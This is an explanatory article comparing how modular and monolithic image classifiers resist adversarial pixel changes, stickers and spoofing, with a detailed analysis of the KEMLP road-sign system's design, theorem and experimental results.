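# Modular and monolithic visual classifiers: how well each resists adversarial inputs and spoofing

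## The two designs and how attacks on them are measured

A visual classifier is a program that takes an image and returns a label, such as "stop sign" or "golden retriever". Most current classifiers are neural networks trained on large sets of labelled photographs. Usually one network does the whole job. The alternative is to split the job among detectors for particular features, such as a shape or a colour, and compute the label from their outputs.

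Both designs make mistakes on images that someone has deliberately altered. The split design is harder to fool with some attacks but not others, depending largely on the rule that combines its detectors. Its reputation for being harder to fool comes from the idea that an attacker must deceive several detectors at once.

### One network or several detectors

A monolithic classifier is one network that engineers train end to end, from pixels to label, without prescribing any features in between. To recognize a stop sign, it may end up relying on the red paint, the eight sides, the white letters, or some faint texture that no person would notice. The label "stop sign" on a training photograph doesn't specify which of these to use.

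A modular classifier computes its label from the outputs of several detectors, each of which serves a stated feature or subtask. For the stop sign, detectors d₁, d₂ and d₃ could detect an octagonal outline, a red surface and the word STOP. A combiner g, which is a rule or a small model, turns their outputs into a label, so the label for an image x is g(d₁(x), d₂(x), d₃(x)). The combiner can be as simple as "report a stop sign if all three detectors fire". In a strict version of the design, the combiner never receives the image, so an attacker can influence the label only by changing the detectors' outputs.

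A modular classifier needs someone to choose its features and supply labels for them. Traffic authorities have already done much of this work for road signs, whose shapes, colours and wording follow published rules, but no such specification exists for an object like a golden retriever.

### How engineers train a modular classifier

With separate training, each detector learns from its own images and labels, and a fixed rule combines the results. Training never adjusts the octagon detector in response to an error in the final label. Engineers can also replace that detector without changing the rest of the system.

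In two-stage training, engineers train the combiner as well as the detectors. They finish the detectors first, freeze them, and then fit the combiner to their outputs. This can, for instance, give less weight to a colour detector that is unreliable under street lighting.

Joint training adjusts everything at the same time, so that errors in the final label feed back through the combiner into the detectors. Sitawarin, Pongmala and colleagues (2023), in *Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness*, built a system of this type. One network marks the parts of an object pixel by pixel, and a tiny classifier derives the label from the marked parts alone. Training minimises a weighted sum of two errors:

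loss = (1 − c) × label error + c × part error

The weight c lies between 0 and 1. As c approaches 0, the part labels count less, and the first network can pass on any pattern that helps with the final label, whether or not it corresponds to a part. The system would still have two stages, but the first might no longer detect parts.

Sitawarin and colleagues' system has modules and also learns from part labels, while an ordinary network has neither. If their system withstands attacks better, either difference could be the reason. To separate them, one would have to give a monolithic network the same part labels as an extra training task, or train the modular system without them.

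### What the attacker may change

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, often invisibly, so that a classifier gets it wrong. The 2024 essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* explains that the usual method uses the same mathematics as training. A training algorithm computes how the error would change with each of the network's parameters and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. An attacker instead computes how the error would change with each pixel and adjusts the pixels to increase it. Each pixel needs to change only slightly, because thousands of tiny changes add up.

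Researchers cap the change with a limit called epsilon (ε). Image files commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an ε of 8/255 lets each value change by at most 8, or about 3% of the range. All the images within that limit of the original form its epsilon ball. The usual limit is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain very small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and 4/255 for ImageNet, which contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

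A robustness figure means little without its ε. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) report a CIFAR-10 classifier that labels 91.74% of test images correctly under attack at 2/255, but only 72.03% at 8/255. Some researchers cap something else, such as the sum of the squared changes (the ℓ₂ limit), and a classifier that resists one kind of change may not resist another. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) caps the number of pixels that change, allowing 20 for robust CIFAR-10 models and 20 to 100 for ImageNet.

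An attacker targeting a real stop sign usually has no access to the camera's pixel values, but can put stickers on the sign or add a patch, which is a printed area with a pattern as conspicuous as the attacker likes. The pattern has to work from many distances and angles. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), researchers put black and white stickers on a stop sign. The classifier returned the wrong label they had chosen in 100% of laboratory images and 84.8% of video frames from a moving vehicle.

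Lu and colleagues soon reported that the stickers did not fool the best object detectors of the time, networks that find and label objects in a whole scene. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), which recounts the exchange, describes an attack that places a dotted sticker on the camera lens instead of the sign. This leaves the object untouched, and the sticker is inconspicuous to someone viewing the camera's images.

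These are examples of evasion, in which an attacker makes a system miss or mislabel something that is there. In spoofing, the attacker makes a system report something that is not there. An attacker can spoof with invisible pixel changes, or just print a stop sign and hold it up. A good print has the octagon, the red and the word, so all three feature detectors would fire, and each would be right about its own feature. Adding detectors helps against a fake only if at least one responds to something the fake lacks.

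### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which show how to change the pixels. For a modular classifier, a description of the attack must also specify which components the attacker knows. They might have a copy of the octagon detector, because the engineers downloaded it from a public site, but know nothing about the combiner. In a black-box attack, the attacker either sees only the model's outputs or computes the pixel changes on a substitute model and hopes they also work on the target.

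White-box attacks can succeed far more often than black-box ones. *RobustBlack* (2024) compares attacks on four ImageNet classifiers with strong defences. AutoAttack, a mostly white-box test, succeeded 26 to 28% of the time, while two black-box attacks succeeded 0.4 to 1.1% of the time. Surviving black-box attacks may therefore be very weak evidence that a modular system is robust, especially if the comparison model faced white-box attacks.

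An adaptive attack targets the whole defended system, including its combiner and any checks. This matters because a standard attack can fail even when the system is not robust. One cause is gradient masking, where the gradients exist but give the attacker no useful direction. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of machine learning for reading ballots, includes a simple test for it. At an ε of 255/255, the attacker may replace the entire image, so no classifier should keep any accuracy. One standard gradient attack still left a network with 16% accuracy, which showed that the attack had failed and was not evidence that the network was robust.

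Modular classifiers are prone to this problem. If a detector outputs a hard yes or no, a tiny change to a pixel almost never alters the output, so the gradient is zero and the standard attack cannot use it to find how to change the image. A competent attacker would target the detector's internal score instead. Sitawarin and colleagues avoided this problem by making every step of their system differentiable, so that gradients pass through the combiner and gradient attacks give a fairer test. Where designers have not done this, a high score under standard attacks is weak evidence of robustness, and adaptive attacks have broken many published defences that looked sound.

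### Adversarial training and AutoAttack

The most successful defence for monolithic classifiers is adversarial training, which means generating adversarial examples during training and teaching the network to label them correctly. If θ stands for the network's parameters, δ for the change to the image and y for the correct label, the aim is to find

the θ that minimises the average, over training images, of [ the largest error on (x + δ, y) for any δ within ε ]

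The inner part is the attacker's problem and the outer part is the defender's. Nobody can solve the inner part exactly for a large network, so researchers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD takes a small step that raises the error, brings any pixel that exceeds the limit back within it, and repeats. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used ten such steps per image, so a round of training takes about nine times as much computation as usual.

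Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy, the share of unaltered images that a classifier labels correctly. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared adversarially trained models with published figures for ordinary networks of the same architecture. The robust models scored 8.5 percentage points lower on average on ImageNet, and the gap was 14 points on CIFAR-100 for the ten models with an exact architectural match.

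Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly both before and after a specified attack of a specified size. Most researchers now use AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It runs four attacks with fixed settings, so researchers don't have to tune them for each model. AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four fail. APGD-CE and APGD-DLR are refined versions of PGD that try to increase different measures of error, FAB searches for the smallest change that flips the label, and Square Attack is black-box.

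The attacks are mixed deliberately because Croce and Hein found classifiers on which some of them failed dramatically but at least one always worked well. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) notes that Square Attack needs no gradients, so masked gradients are unlikely to inflate the measured robustness.

Networks without adversarial training do very badly on this test. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack, lists an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy at 8/255. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of many image classifiers, uses milder attacks for its main results because AutoAttack reduced the robust accuracy of nearly all models without adversarial training to below 10%.

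AutoAttack is a standard attack, not an adaptive one, and this limitation matters particularly for modular systems. The maintainers of RobustBench say that adaptive tests take too long and are hard to standardise, so they restrict the models they accept instead. As Huang and colleagues note, the leaderboard excludes defences that use randomness or run an optimisation loop during prediction. The paper *RobustBench* also invites outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks, especially where AutoAttack flags a possible overestimate. Such attacks would be especially useful for testing a modular classifier with an unusual combiner.

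Testing a classifier with an attack gives only an upper limit on its robustness, because a better attack may fool it more often. Certified accuracy gives a lower limit. It is the share of images for which there is a proof that the label stays correct under every change up to a stated size.

A robust accuracy of 100% is also not a realistic target. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes and estimated from the trend that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 would level off near 90%. From a small study with volunteers, they estimated that human accuracy levels off near 90% too, because AutoAttack had altered about one image in ten so much that the original label no longer fitted.

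### How the combiner shifts the risk

Suppose an attack on the stop-sign system independently fools each of the three detectors with probability 0.3, whether the goal is to make a detector fire wrongly or to make it miss.

If the combiner requires all three detectors to fire, a spoofing attack has to fool every one of them, which happens with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027. But an evasion attack only has to stop at least one from firing, which happens with probability 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.657. Under a majority vote, either attack has to fool at least two detectors, which happens with probability 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216.

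| Combiner reports a stop sign if | Spoofing succeeds | Evasion succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| a single detector fires (no others exist) | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| all three detectors fire | 0.027 | 0.657 |
| at least two of three fire | 0.216 | 0.216 |
| any one of three fires | 0.657 | 0.027 |

The strict rule makes spoofing about eleven times less likely than with a single detector, but more than doubles the chance of evasion. Adding detectors strengthens both effects. With ten detectors that must all fire, spoofing succeeds about six times in a million, and evasion succeeds 97% of the time. That trade-off might be acceptable for an entrance gate that scans faces, where a false rejection is mostly a nuisance, but not for a car that must not miss a stop sign.

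Evasion does not always give the attacker what he wants. If he hides the word STOP, the strict system returns no label, and whether that is harmless depends on what the car does next. To get the sign labeled as a speed-limit sign, he must also satisfy every detector for speed-limit signs, which is again a spoofing problem.

The majority vote improves modestly on a single detector in both columns, and only because 0.3 is below one half. If the attack fools each detector with probability 0.7, a majority vote raises its chance of success to 0.784. White-box attacks fool undefended networks far more often than that, so a vote among undefended detectors would offer little protection if they are as fragile as those networks.

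These figures assume that the detectors fail independently, but the detectors in the example read the same pixels. If an alteration fools either all three or none, every rule in the table gives a probability of 0.3. If the detectors behave this way in half of all cases and fail independently in the rest, spoofing under the strict rule succeeds with probability 0.16, about six times the figure for independent detectors.

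There are reasons to expect the three detectors to fail together. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out that an adversarial example made for one model often fools others, which may even return the same wrong label. One explanation, from Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, is that networks learn patterns that do predict the label but that tiny pixel changes can disrupt. Networks that learn from similar photographs would pick up similar patterns. A white-box attacker can also search directly for a single change that raises the error of all three detectors at once.

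Detectors for an outline, a colour and a word learn from different labels and may depend on different patterns. The attacker has to fit all the changes into one epsilon ball, and a change that fools the colour detector may not affect the outline detector. Similarly, stickers over the letters leave the edge of the sign intact. The low transfer rates in *RobustBlack* also show that models do not always fail together. Experiments on actual systems are still needed to determine whether detectors that share an image fail independently enough to be worth combining.

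*RobustBlack* gives a reason for caution about adding components. The classifier that best resisted AutoAttack combined a robust network with an ordinary one, but it did worse than the other leading models against black-box attacks. Attackers often develop black-box attacks on substitute models that resemble ordinary networks, so the ordinary half made the combination vulnerable to them.

### How robust monolithic classifiers are now

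Beating an undefended network under attack is easy, so it is fairer to compare a modular classifier with the best adversarially trained monolithic classifiers. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) hold the RobustBench records with *MeanSparse*, which damps small variations in the internal features of networks that have already been adversarially trained. At 8/255 their best models reach 75.28% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 44.78% on CIFAR-100, and at 4/255 they reach 62.12% on ImageNet. Bunzel gives the matching clean accuracies as 93.6%, 75.13% and 78.80%, and observed in July 2026 that the newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024. More recent work has not clearly improved on these results. Huang and colleagues reached a higher clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 (95.13%) but a lower robust one (72.03%), and their best ImageNet result, with a mid-sized network, was 56.42%. Even the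 strongest of these models do not classify images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated images on which pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. On images built to set it against another model, each classifier matched individual participants' choices 49 to 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. The majority choice of the other participants matched them 85 to 87% of the time.

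## Road signs recognised from shape, border and content

*Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (Gürel, Qi and colleagues, 2021) presents KEMLP, a modular system based on the known designs of road signs. It keeps an ordinary monolithic classifier, called the main classifier, and adds detectors for a sign's border and content. A combiner compares the main classifier's label with the detectors' outputs and can override that label.

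In the experiments, KEMLP resisted stickers, pixel changes and simulated weather far better than the main classifier did alone. But none of the experiments attacked the classifier and all its detectors together, so they don't show how well KEMLP would resist an attacker who knows the whole system.

### Two kinds of rule

In a permissive rule, a feature implies a label, such as "if the border is an octagon, the sign is a stop sign". In a preventative rule, a label implies a feature, such as "if the sign is a stop sign, its border is an octagon". Each rule uses a detector that outputs 1 if it finds the feature and 0 if it doesn't.

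The direction of the rule determines when the detector's output matters. A permissive detector has an effect only when it fires, which counts in favour of the label, while a preventative detector has an effect only when it does not fire, which counts against the label.

Some features can support only one kind of rule. Signs for 50 km/h and 20 km/h must both have a round border, so the lack of one rules out both, but establishing that the limit is 50 takes a feature such as the digits 50.

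If KEMLP used only permissive rules, it would behave much like a system that reports a stop sign when any detector fires, which is hard to evade but easy to spoof. With only preventative rules, it would be closer to a system that requires every detector to fire, which is easy to evade. KEMLP uses both kinds and learns how much weight to give each detector.

### How the combiner reaches a label

The combiner is a factor graph, a probability model in which small functions, or factors, score how well pairs of variables fit together. Take the question "is this a stop sign?", and let o be KEMLP's answer (1 for yes, 0 for no). Let s\* be the main classifier's answer, sᵢ the output of a permissive detector and sⱼ the output of a preventative one. There are three types of factor:

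- f\* is 1 if o equals s\*, and 0 otherwise.
- fᵢ is 0 if the permissive detector fires but o is 0, and 1 otherwise.
- fⱼ is 0 if the preventative detector is silent but o is 1, and 1 otherwise.

So a factor is 0 only when the answer conflicts with the classifier or breaks a rule. Each factor has a weight w, and each answer has a constant b₀ or b₁ that reflects how common it is. The probability of an answer is

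P(o) ∝ exp( bₒ + w\* f\* + Σ wᵢ fᵢ + Σ wⱼ fⱼ )

Since o can only be 0 or 1, this reduces to a single score, where b is b₁ − b₀:

score = b + w\*(2s\* − 1) + Σ wᵢ sᵢ − Σ wⱼ (1 − sⱼ)

P(stop sign) = 1 / (1 + exp(−score))

KEMLP outputs "stop sign" if the score is above zero. When there are more than two labels, it computes a probability for each and picks the most probable label.

For example, suppose there is one octagon detector of each kind, the main classifier has weight 1, both detectors have weight 2, and b is 0.

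| Image and attack | Main classifier | Permissive detector | Preventative detector | Score | P(stop sign) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, no attack | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.95 |
| Stop sign, classifier fooled | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Stop sign, classifier and permissive detector fooled | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.27 |
| Speed-limit sign, classifier fooled | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0.27 |
| Speed-limit sign, classifier and preventative detector fooled | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |

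With these weights, KEMLP amounts to a majority vote among the classifier and two detectors. An attacker who fools only the classifier fails in both directions, but fooling one detector as well is enough to succeed.

Other weights can let one component decide the label. *COLEP* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024), which presents a later system with similar rules, describes an attack that makes the main classifier 90% confident that a speed-limit sign is a stop sign. The octagon detector correctly gives a probability of 0 that the sign is an octagon. If the octagon rule has weight w, the corrected probability of a stop sign is 0.9 / (0.1eʷ + 0.9). A weight of 2 lowers it only to 0.55, so the attack still succeeds, while a weight of 3 lowers it to 0.31. The label changes at a weight of about 2.2.

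### How KEMLP learns the weights

To train KEMLP, Gürel and colleagues first trained the detectors, then chose the weights by maximum likelihood, which means they picked the weights that made the correct labels of the training images most probable.

A combiner trained only on unaltered images is useless, because the main classifier is almost always right on them and receives nearly all the weight. KEMLP then just repeats the main classifier's label. To prevent this, Gürel and colleagues added artificial adversarial samples, made by randomly changing the main classifier's output, so that the combiner had to use the detectors to get those samples right.

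The share of such samples, the adversarial ratio, represents how often the designers expect attacks. Gürel and colleagues tried eleven ratios from 0 to 1 and reported the best results. The best ratio was 0.8 for the white-box pixel attacks, 0.4 for the stickers, and 0.2 for natural corruptions and black-box attacks. Someone who deploys the system can't adjust the ratio to each attack, so these results are somewhat optimistic. With a fixed ratio of 0.5, KEMLP still improved on the main classifiers across the attacks.

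A more serious concern is that the artificial samples change the main classifier's output but not the detectors' outputs. The combiner therefore learns weights that favour the detectors when the classifier is attacked. If an attacker fooled the detectors instead, those weights would favour the wrong outputs.

### The border and content detectors

Gürel and colleagues chose 12 of the 43 sign types in GTSRB, a collection of photographs of German road signs. They used 14,880 images for training and 3,888 for testing, all reduced to 32 × 32 pixels. They wrote one permissive and one preventative rule for each sign type, 24 in total.

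Every preventative rule uses the border. Six signs, including the stop, yield and "do not enter" signs, each have a border unique in the set, so their permissive rules use the border too. Each of the other six has one of two shared borders, and their permissive rules use the content instead: the digits 20, 50 or 120, one of two arrows, or a blank circle.

KEMLP's detectors use non-neural steps only to prepare the image, and neural networks make every decision. To examine a border, KEMLP first runs GrabCut, a traditional algorithm that separates an object from its background. It then keeps only the border pixels and passes them to a small convolutional network, the usual type of neural network for images. To examine the content, it uses GrabCut to remove the surroundings and an edge operator to trace the outlines of what is left, and another network then recognises the digits or arrows.

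The complete system contains 19 networks:

- the main classifier
- eight preventative border detectors
- six permissive border detectors
- three permissive detectors for the arrows and the blank circle
- one digit recogniser.

Permissive and preventative border detectors differ in their place in the combiner and in how they are trained. Training penalises a permissive detector much more for a false alarm than for a miss, so it fires only when the evidence is strong. It penalises a preventative detector more for a miss, so the detector's failure to fire is evidence that the border is absent.

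These detectors learn from labels no richer than an ordinary sign classifier's. The stop sign is the only octagonal sign in the set, so an octagon detector learns from the same labels as a stop-sign classifier would, and differs mainly in seeing only the border. Any robustness it adds must come from that restricted view, from its separate training or from the combiner. Gürel and colleagues did not report how the detectors perform without the main classifier, or how a monolithic network performs on the prepared images. Either test would help to show which of these three sources matters.

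### What the theorem promises

Gürel and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that enough detectors will make KEMLP robust. They describe each detector by a truth rate α and a false rate ε. This ε is unrelated to the size of an attack, which most papers on adversarial examples also call ε.

In slides on the paper, Gürel and colleagues express α and ε as error rates. For a permissive detector, α is how often it fires on signs that have the label, and ε is how often it fires on signs that don't. For a preventative detector, α is how often it is silent on signs without the label, and ε is how often it is silent on signs with it. A good detector of either kind has a high α and a low ε.

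The central assumption is independence. Once the correct label is given, and whether the image is clean or attacked, the classifier and the detectors must make their errors independently:

P(all outputs | y) = P(s\* | y) × Π P(sᵢ | y) × Π P(sⱼ | y)

Corollary 1 considers a simplified case. There are n permissive and n preventative detectors, all with the same α and ε, and α is greater than ε. The main classifier is right on every clean image and wrong on every attacked one. If half the images are attacked, its answer carries no information, so the combiner ignores it and takes a majority vote of the detectors. The result is

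weighted robust accuracy ≥ 1 − exp( −2n(α − ε)² )

Weighted robust accuracy is the average of the accuracies on clean and attacked images, weighted by how common each is. With n = 5, α = 0.8 and ε = 0.3, the exponent is −2 × 5 × 0.5² = −2.5, and exp(−2.5) is 0.082, so the accuracy is at least 0.918. The main classifier alone would score 0.5. As n increases, the bound approaches 1.

The published proof mistakenly applies a standard inequality as if the sum had n votes, when it has 2n, n of each kind. With 2n votes, the inequality gives 1 − exp(−n(α − ε)²), or 0.71 in this example. Calculating the probability directly, and counting every tie as an error, gives 0.923. The published figure still holds here, but it can overstate the accuracy when there are many detectors that are barely better than chance.

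The independence assumption matters much more. Suppose the five permissive detectors always agree with one another, and so do the five preventative ones, while each detector keeps the same α and ε. On a stop sign, the permissive group fires with probability 0.8 and the preventative group fires with probability 0.7. Both groups are right with probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and both are wrong with probability 0.06. In the remaining 38% of cases, they cancel out. If ties again count as errors, accuracy drops from 0.923 to 0.56, and a hundred detectors of each kind would do no better than one of each.

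If a single change to the image fools all ten detectors, the accuracy on attacked images is zero. If half the images are attacked, the weighted accuracy then can't exceed 0.5, however many detectors there are. The corollary excludes this case by assuming that α and ε are the same on clean and attacked images. It therefore assumes that the individual detectors are robust and proves that a vote among them is robust too.

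Independence is doubtful for stop signs because the permissive and preventative octagon detectors are networks of the same design and receive the same border pixels from the same GrabCut step. If GrabCut selects the wrong region, both detectors receive the wrong pixels.

KEMLP also has too few detectors for the theorem to give a strong bound. Each sign has one detector of each kind, so n is 1, and even flawless detectors (α = 1, ε = 0) would give a bound of only 0.865, or 0.63 after correcting the proof. Theorem 2 gives a condition under which KEMLP is guaranteed to beat its main classifier. With the rates from the example and a main classifier that is right only on clean images, meeting that condition takes 14 detectors of each kind. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so KEMLP might still do well with fewer, though the evidence for that has to come from the experiments.

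### Results against stickers

For the physical attack, Gürel and colleagues replaced the German stop signs with American ones and used the stickers from *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. Their main classifier was the network those stickers were designed to fool. Both the main classifier alone and KEMLP classified all the clean signs correctly. On the signs with stickers, the main classifier's accuracy was 5% and KEMLP's was 87.5%.

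The test used 40 stop signs, so these percentages correspond to 2 and 35 signs. Sampling error can't explain such a large difference, but the second figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 95%. Gürel and colleagues added the stickers digitally, without printing them or photographing signs from different distances and angles.

On the same test, monolithic classifiers adversarially trained at attack sizes of 4, 8, 16 and 32 (out of 255) had accuracies of 12.5%, 37.5%, 50% and 32.5%. DOA, a more specialised form of adversarial training, places a small rectangle of adversarial noise on each training image, much like a sticker. With rectangles of 5 × 5 pixels, the classifier did better, labelling 90% of the stickered signs correctly, one sign more than KEMLP with the ordinary classifier. Its accuracy on clean signs was 95%, two signs fewer than KEMLP's. Accuracy on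 stickered signs depended heavily on the rectangle size, falling to 32.5% with 7 × 7 rectangles.

KEMLP can also use one of these defended networks as its main classifier. It reached 90% with each of the adversarially trained networks and 100% with either version of DOA. Clean accuracy was 100% in every case.

The sticker attack is a particularly favourable test for KEMLP. The stickers were designed to fool the main classifier, and they sit on the face of the sign, whereas the two octagon detectors use only its border. Someone attacking KEMLP could put the stickers along the border instead.

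### Results against pixel changes

The pixel attacks used 1,000 steps of projected gradient descent on the main classifier, with full knowledge of its parameters. This table shows the percentage of the 3,888 test images that each system labelled correctly. In the first column, "trained at 8" means adversarial training with changes of up to 8/255.

| Main classifier | System | Clean | Size 4 | Size 8 | Size 16 | Size 32 |
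|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | alone | 99.38 | 67.31 | 43.13 | 13.50 | 3.63 |
| | with KEMLP | 98.28 | 85.39 | 71.76 | 48.89 | 26.13 |
| Trained at 4 | alone | 97.94 | 87.94 | 68.85 | 38.66 | 8.77 |
| | with KEMLP | 97.89 | 92.80 | 79.58 | 57.48 | 28.58 |
| Trained at 8 | alone | 93.72 | 84.21 | 71.76 | 43.16 | 13.01 |
| | with KEMLP | 96.79 | 92.08 | 81.58 | 59.18 | 30.61 |
| Trained at 16 | alone | 84.54 | 78.58 | 71.89 | 55.99 | 19.55 |
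| | with KEMLP | 94.68 | 91.64 | 85.55 | 67.98 | 32.61 |
| Trained at 32 | alone | 74.74 | 70.24 | 65.61 | 56.22 | 29.04 |
| | with KEMLP | 91.46 | 88.58 | 83.23 | 72.02 | 41.90 |

With the ordinary classifier, KEMLP lowers clean accuracy by about one percentage point and raises accuracy under attack by 18 to 35 points. This is a much better trade-off than adversarial training offers. For example, the network trained at attack size 8 has the same 71.76% accuracy at that size as KEMLP with the ordinary classifier, but loses almost six points on clean images.

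KEMLP with the ordinary classifier has no robustness advantage over adversarial training. At each attack size, at least one adversarially trained network scores higher without any detectors: 87.94% against KEMLP's 85.39% at size 4, 71.89% against 71.76% at size 8, 56.22% against 48.89% at size 16, and 29.04% against 26.13% at size 32. The test conditions also favoured KEMLP, because the attacker knew everything about the monolithic networks but only one of KEMLP's 19 networks.

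Combining KEMLP with adversarial training gives the highest scores. KEMLP with the network trained at size 16 reaches 85.55% accuracy at attack size 8 and 94.68% on clean images, the latter ten points higher than the network alone. The detectors correct both the mistakes an attacker causes and those that adversarial training introduces on clean images.

DOA worked well against stickers but gives little protection against pixel changes. At a change size of 8, the accuracy of the version with 5 × 5 rectangles falls to 28.76%, lower than that of the ordinary network. Adding KEMLP raises it to 67.98%.

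These figures aren't comparable with the RobustBench results. The ordinary road-sign network keeps 43.13% accuracy at size 8, whereas the ordinary CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench keeps none. Much of the gap may arise because road signs are designed to be easy to tell apart and this test has only 12 types. Gürel and colleagues also used projected gradient descent alone rather than AutoAttack, so some of the road-sign network's accuracy under attack may reflect a weaker attack.

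The results also suggest that the detectors do not fail independently of the classifier. Between attack sizes 16 and 32, KEMLP's accuracy falls by 23 points, while the ordinary classifier's falls by only 10 because it is already low. The larger pixel changes probably mislead the detectors too, because they can disturb GrabCut and the edge operator even though the attacker designed them for a different network.

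### Results against unforeseen attacks and bad weather

Gürel and colleagues also tested the classifiers on five attacks that none of them had trained on: artificial fog, artificial snow, changes to the image's JPEG-compressed form, striped Gabor noise and elastic warping. Each attack uses gradients to find a version of the distortion that is especially harmful to the main classifier. The table shows percentage accuracy at the stronger of the two settings for each attack.

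| Attack | Ordinary classifier | with KEMLP | Trained at 8 | with KEMLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 34.18 | 62.83 | 23.56 | 63.97 |
| Snow | 24.54 | 53.22 | 34.93 | 57.07 |
| JPEG | 27.01 | 63.40 | 26.16 | 68.70 |
| Gabor | 32.41 | 65.20 | 53.76 | 68.90 |
| Elastic | 24.31 | 52.37 | 24.46 | 49.31 |

Adversarial training helped clearly against Gabor noise, a little against snow and hardly at all against warping and JPEG changes, and it made the network worse in fog. KEMLP improved on the main classifier by 15 to 43 points in every case. This is the best support for the idea behind the system. A stop sign keeps its octagonal shape in fog, and the rule that connects the shape to the sign doesn't depend on which attack the designers expected. The same limitation applies as before, since each attack searched for fog or snow that would fool the main classifier, not the detectors.

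The gains were smaller for natural corruptions, which no attacker has optimised. Only three of the 15 types Gürel and colleagues tried reduced the ordinary classifier's accuracy by more than 10%. KEMLP raised its accuracy from 76.23% to 78.14% in fog, from 57.61% to 72.43% with altered contrast, and from 85.52% to 89.58% with altered brightness.

### The attack that is missing

Gürel and colleagues describe their evaluation as covering 46 attacks and corruptions. These are the sticker attack, the three natural corruptions, and 42 others that come from carrying out 14 attacks in three ways each. The 14 attacks are pixel changes of four sizes and the five unforeseen attacks at two settings each.

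The white-box version targets the main classifier, as in the tables above. One black-box version trains a substitute for the main classifier and attacks the substitute. The other trains a single network to imitate the labels that the complete KEMLP system produces (distillation) and attacks that network.

Only the attack on the distilled network involves the whole system, and it appears to be a poor guide to KEMLP's weaknesses. With the ordinary classifier at attack size 8, KEMLP's accuracy was 76.18% under this attack and 79.53% under the attack on the substitute classifier, compared with 71.76% when the attacker targeted the real main classifier. The adversarial ratio differed between the experiments, so the comparison isn't exact, but the pattern is the same at size 32 (37.50%, 41.85% and 26.13% respectively). A single network trained to copy KEMLP's labels need not have a separate octagon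 detector or a GrabCut step, so attacking it gives little information about how to fool either.

Gürel and colleagues argue that gradient masking is not the only source of the robustness, because the black-box results show similar trends. This is reasonable for the main classifier, but it does not establish that the detectors would withstand an attack designed for them.

KEMLP also did slightly worse than its main classifier in a few of the black-box tests. With the network trained at size 16 and attacked at size 32 using a substitute classifier, accuracy was 73.20% without KEMLP and 70.47% with it. When the main classifier already performs well, less reliable detectors can override its correct labels.

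According to the paper, the whole system was not attacked because some of its components are not differentiable, so the standard white-box attack can't run from end to end. An attacker could get round this by running the gradient-free Square Attack on the complete pipeline, or by replacing GrabCut and the edge operator with differentiable approximations to compute the pixel changes, then checking the result on the real system. The networks after those steps have had no adversarial training, so they would probably offer little resistance.

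Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) argue in *CARE*, a successor with certified guarantees, that such an attack is harder because the attacker must fool several detectors and also make their outputs satisfy the rules. To make a stop sign pass as a 50 km/h sign, the attacker must get the main classifier to report the wrong sign and keep the octagon detectors from responding. Ideally, the digit recogniser should also find a 50 and a border detector should find a circle. The constraint is weaker for an attacker who only wants the stop sign to go unrecognised, because the outputs still satisfy the rules if the classifier and both octagon detectors fail to respond.

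No one seems to have published an independent attack on KEMLP since 2021, so its robustness against an adaptive attacker is unknown, and the white-box figures are best read as an upper limit.

KEMLP was also not tested against spoofing with objects that aren't road signs. Every test image showed one of the 12 sign types, so the system never had to reject anything. *Rogue Signs* (2018) describes such an attack, in which small changes to a harmless sign make a classifier report a traffic sign of the attacker's choice. The attack succeeded in over 95% of frames in a real-world test. Preventative rules could help, because an advertisement without an octagonal border should fail the octagon test. They would help less with a logo that already has the right shape, and not at all with a good copy of a stop sign.

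### The cost of writing rules

KEMLP needs no extra labelling of individual images, because a sign's type determines its border and content. However, someone has to choose features that distinguish the signs, write the rules, and build the preparation steps and detectors that the rules need.

The experiments cover only 12 of the 43 sign types because, according to Gürel and colleagues, covering them all would need much more detailed features and "a heavy engineering workload". They chose common signs with varied appearances, half of which have a border of their own. Many of the remaining signs are warning triangles that differ only in a small pictogram, which is hard to recognise in a 32 × 32 image. The border would help little in telling these signs apart, so the classifier would have to rely mostly on the content detectors.

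The system also has to run 19 networks instead of one, plus GrabCut and the edge operator. The combiner needs little computation as long as it treats the detectors' outputs as fixed, because the score is a sum. Kang and colleagues point out that the computation needed for exact inference in this family of rule-based systems can grow exponentially with the number of detectors. This happens when the combiner has to consider every possible combination of features, and it limits how many rules a larger system could use.

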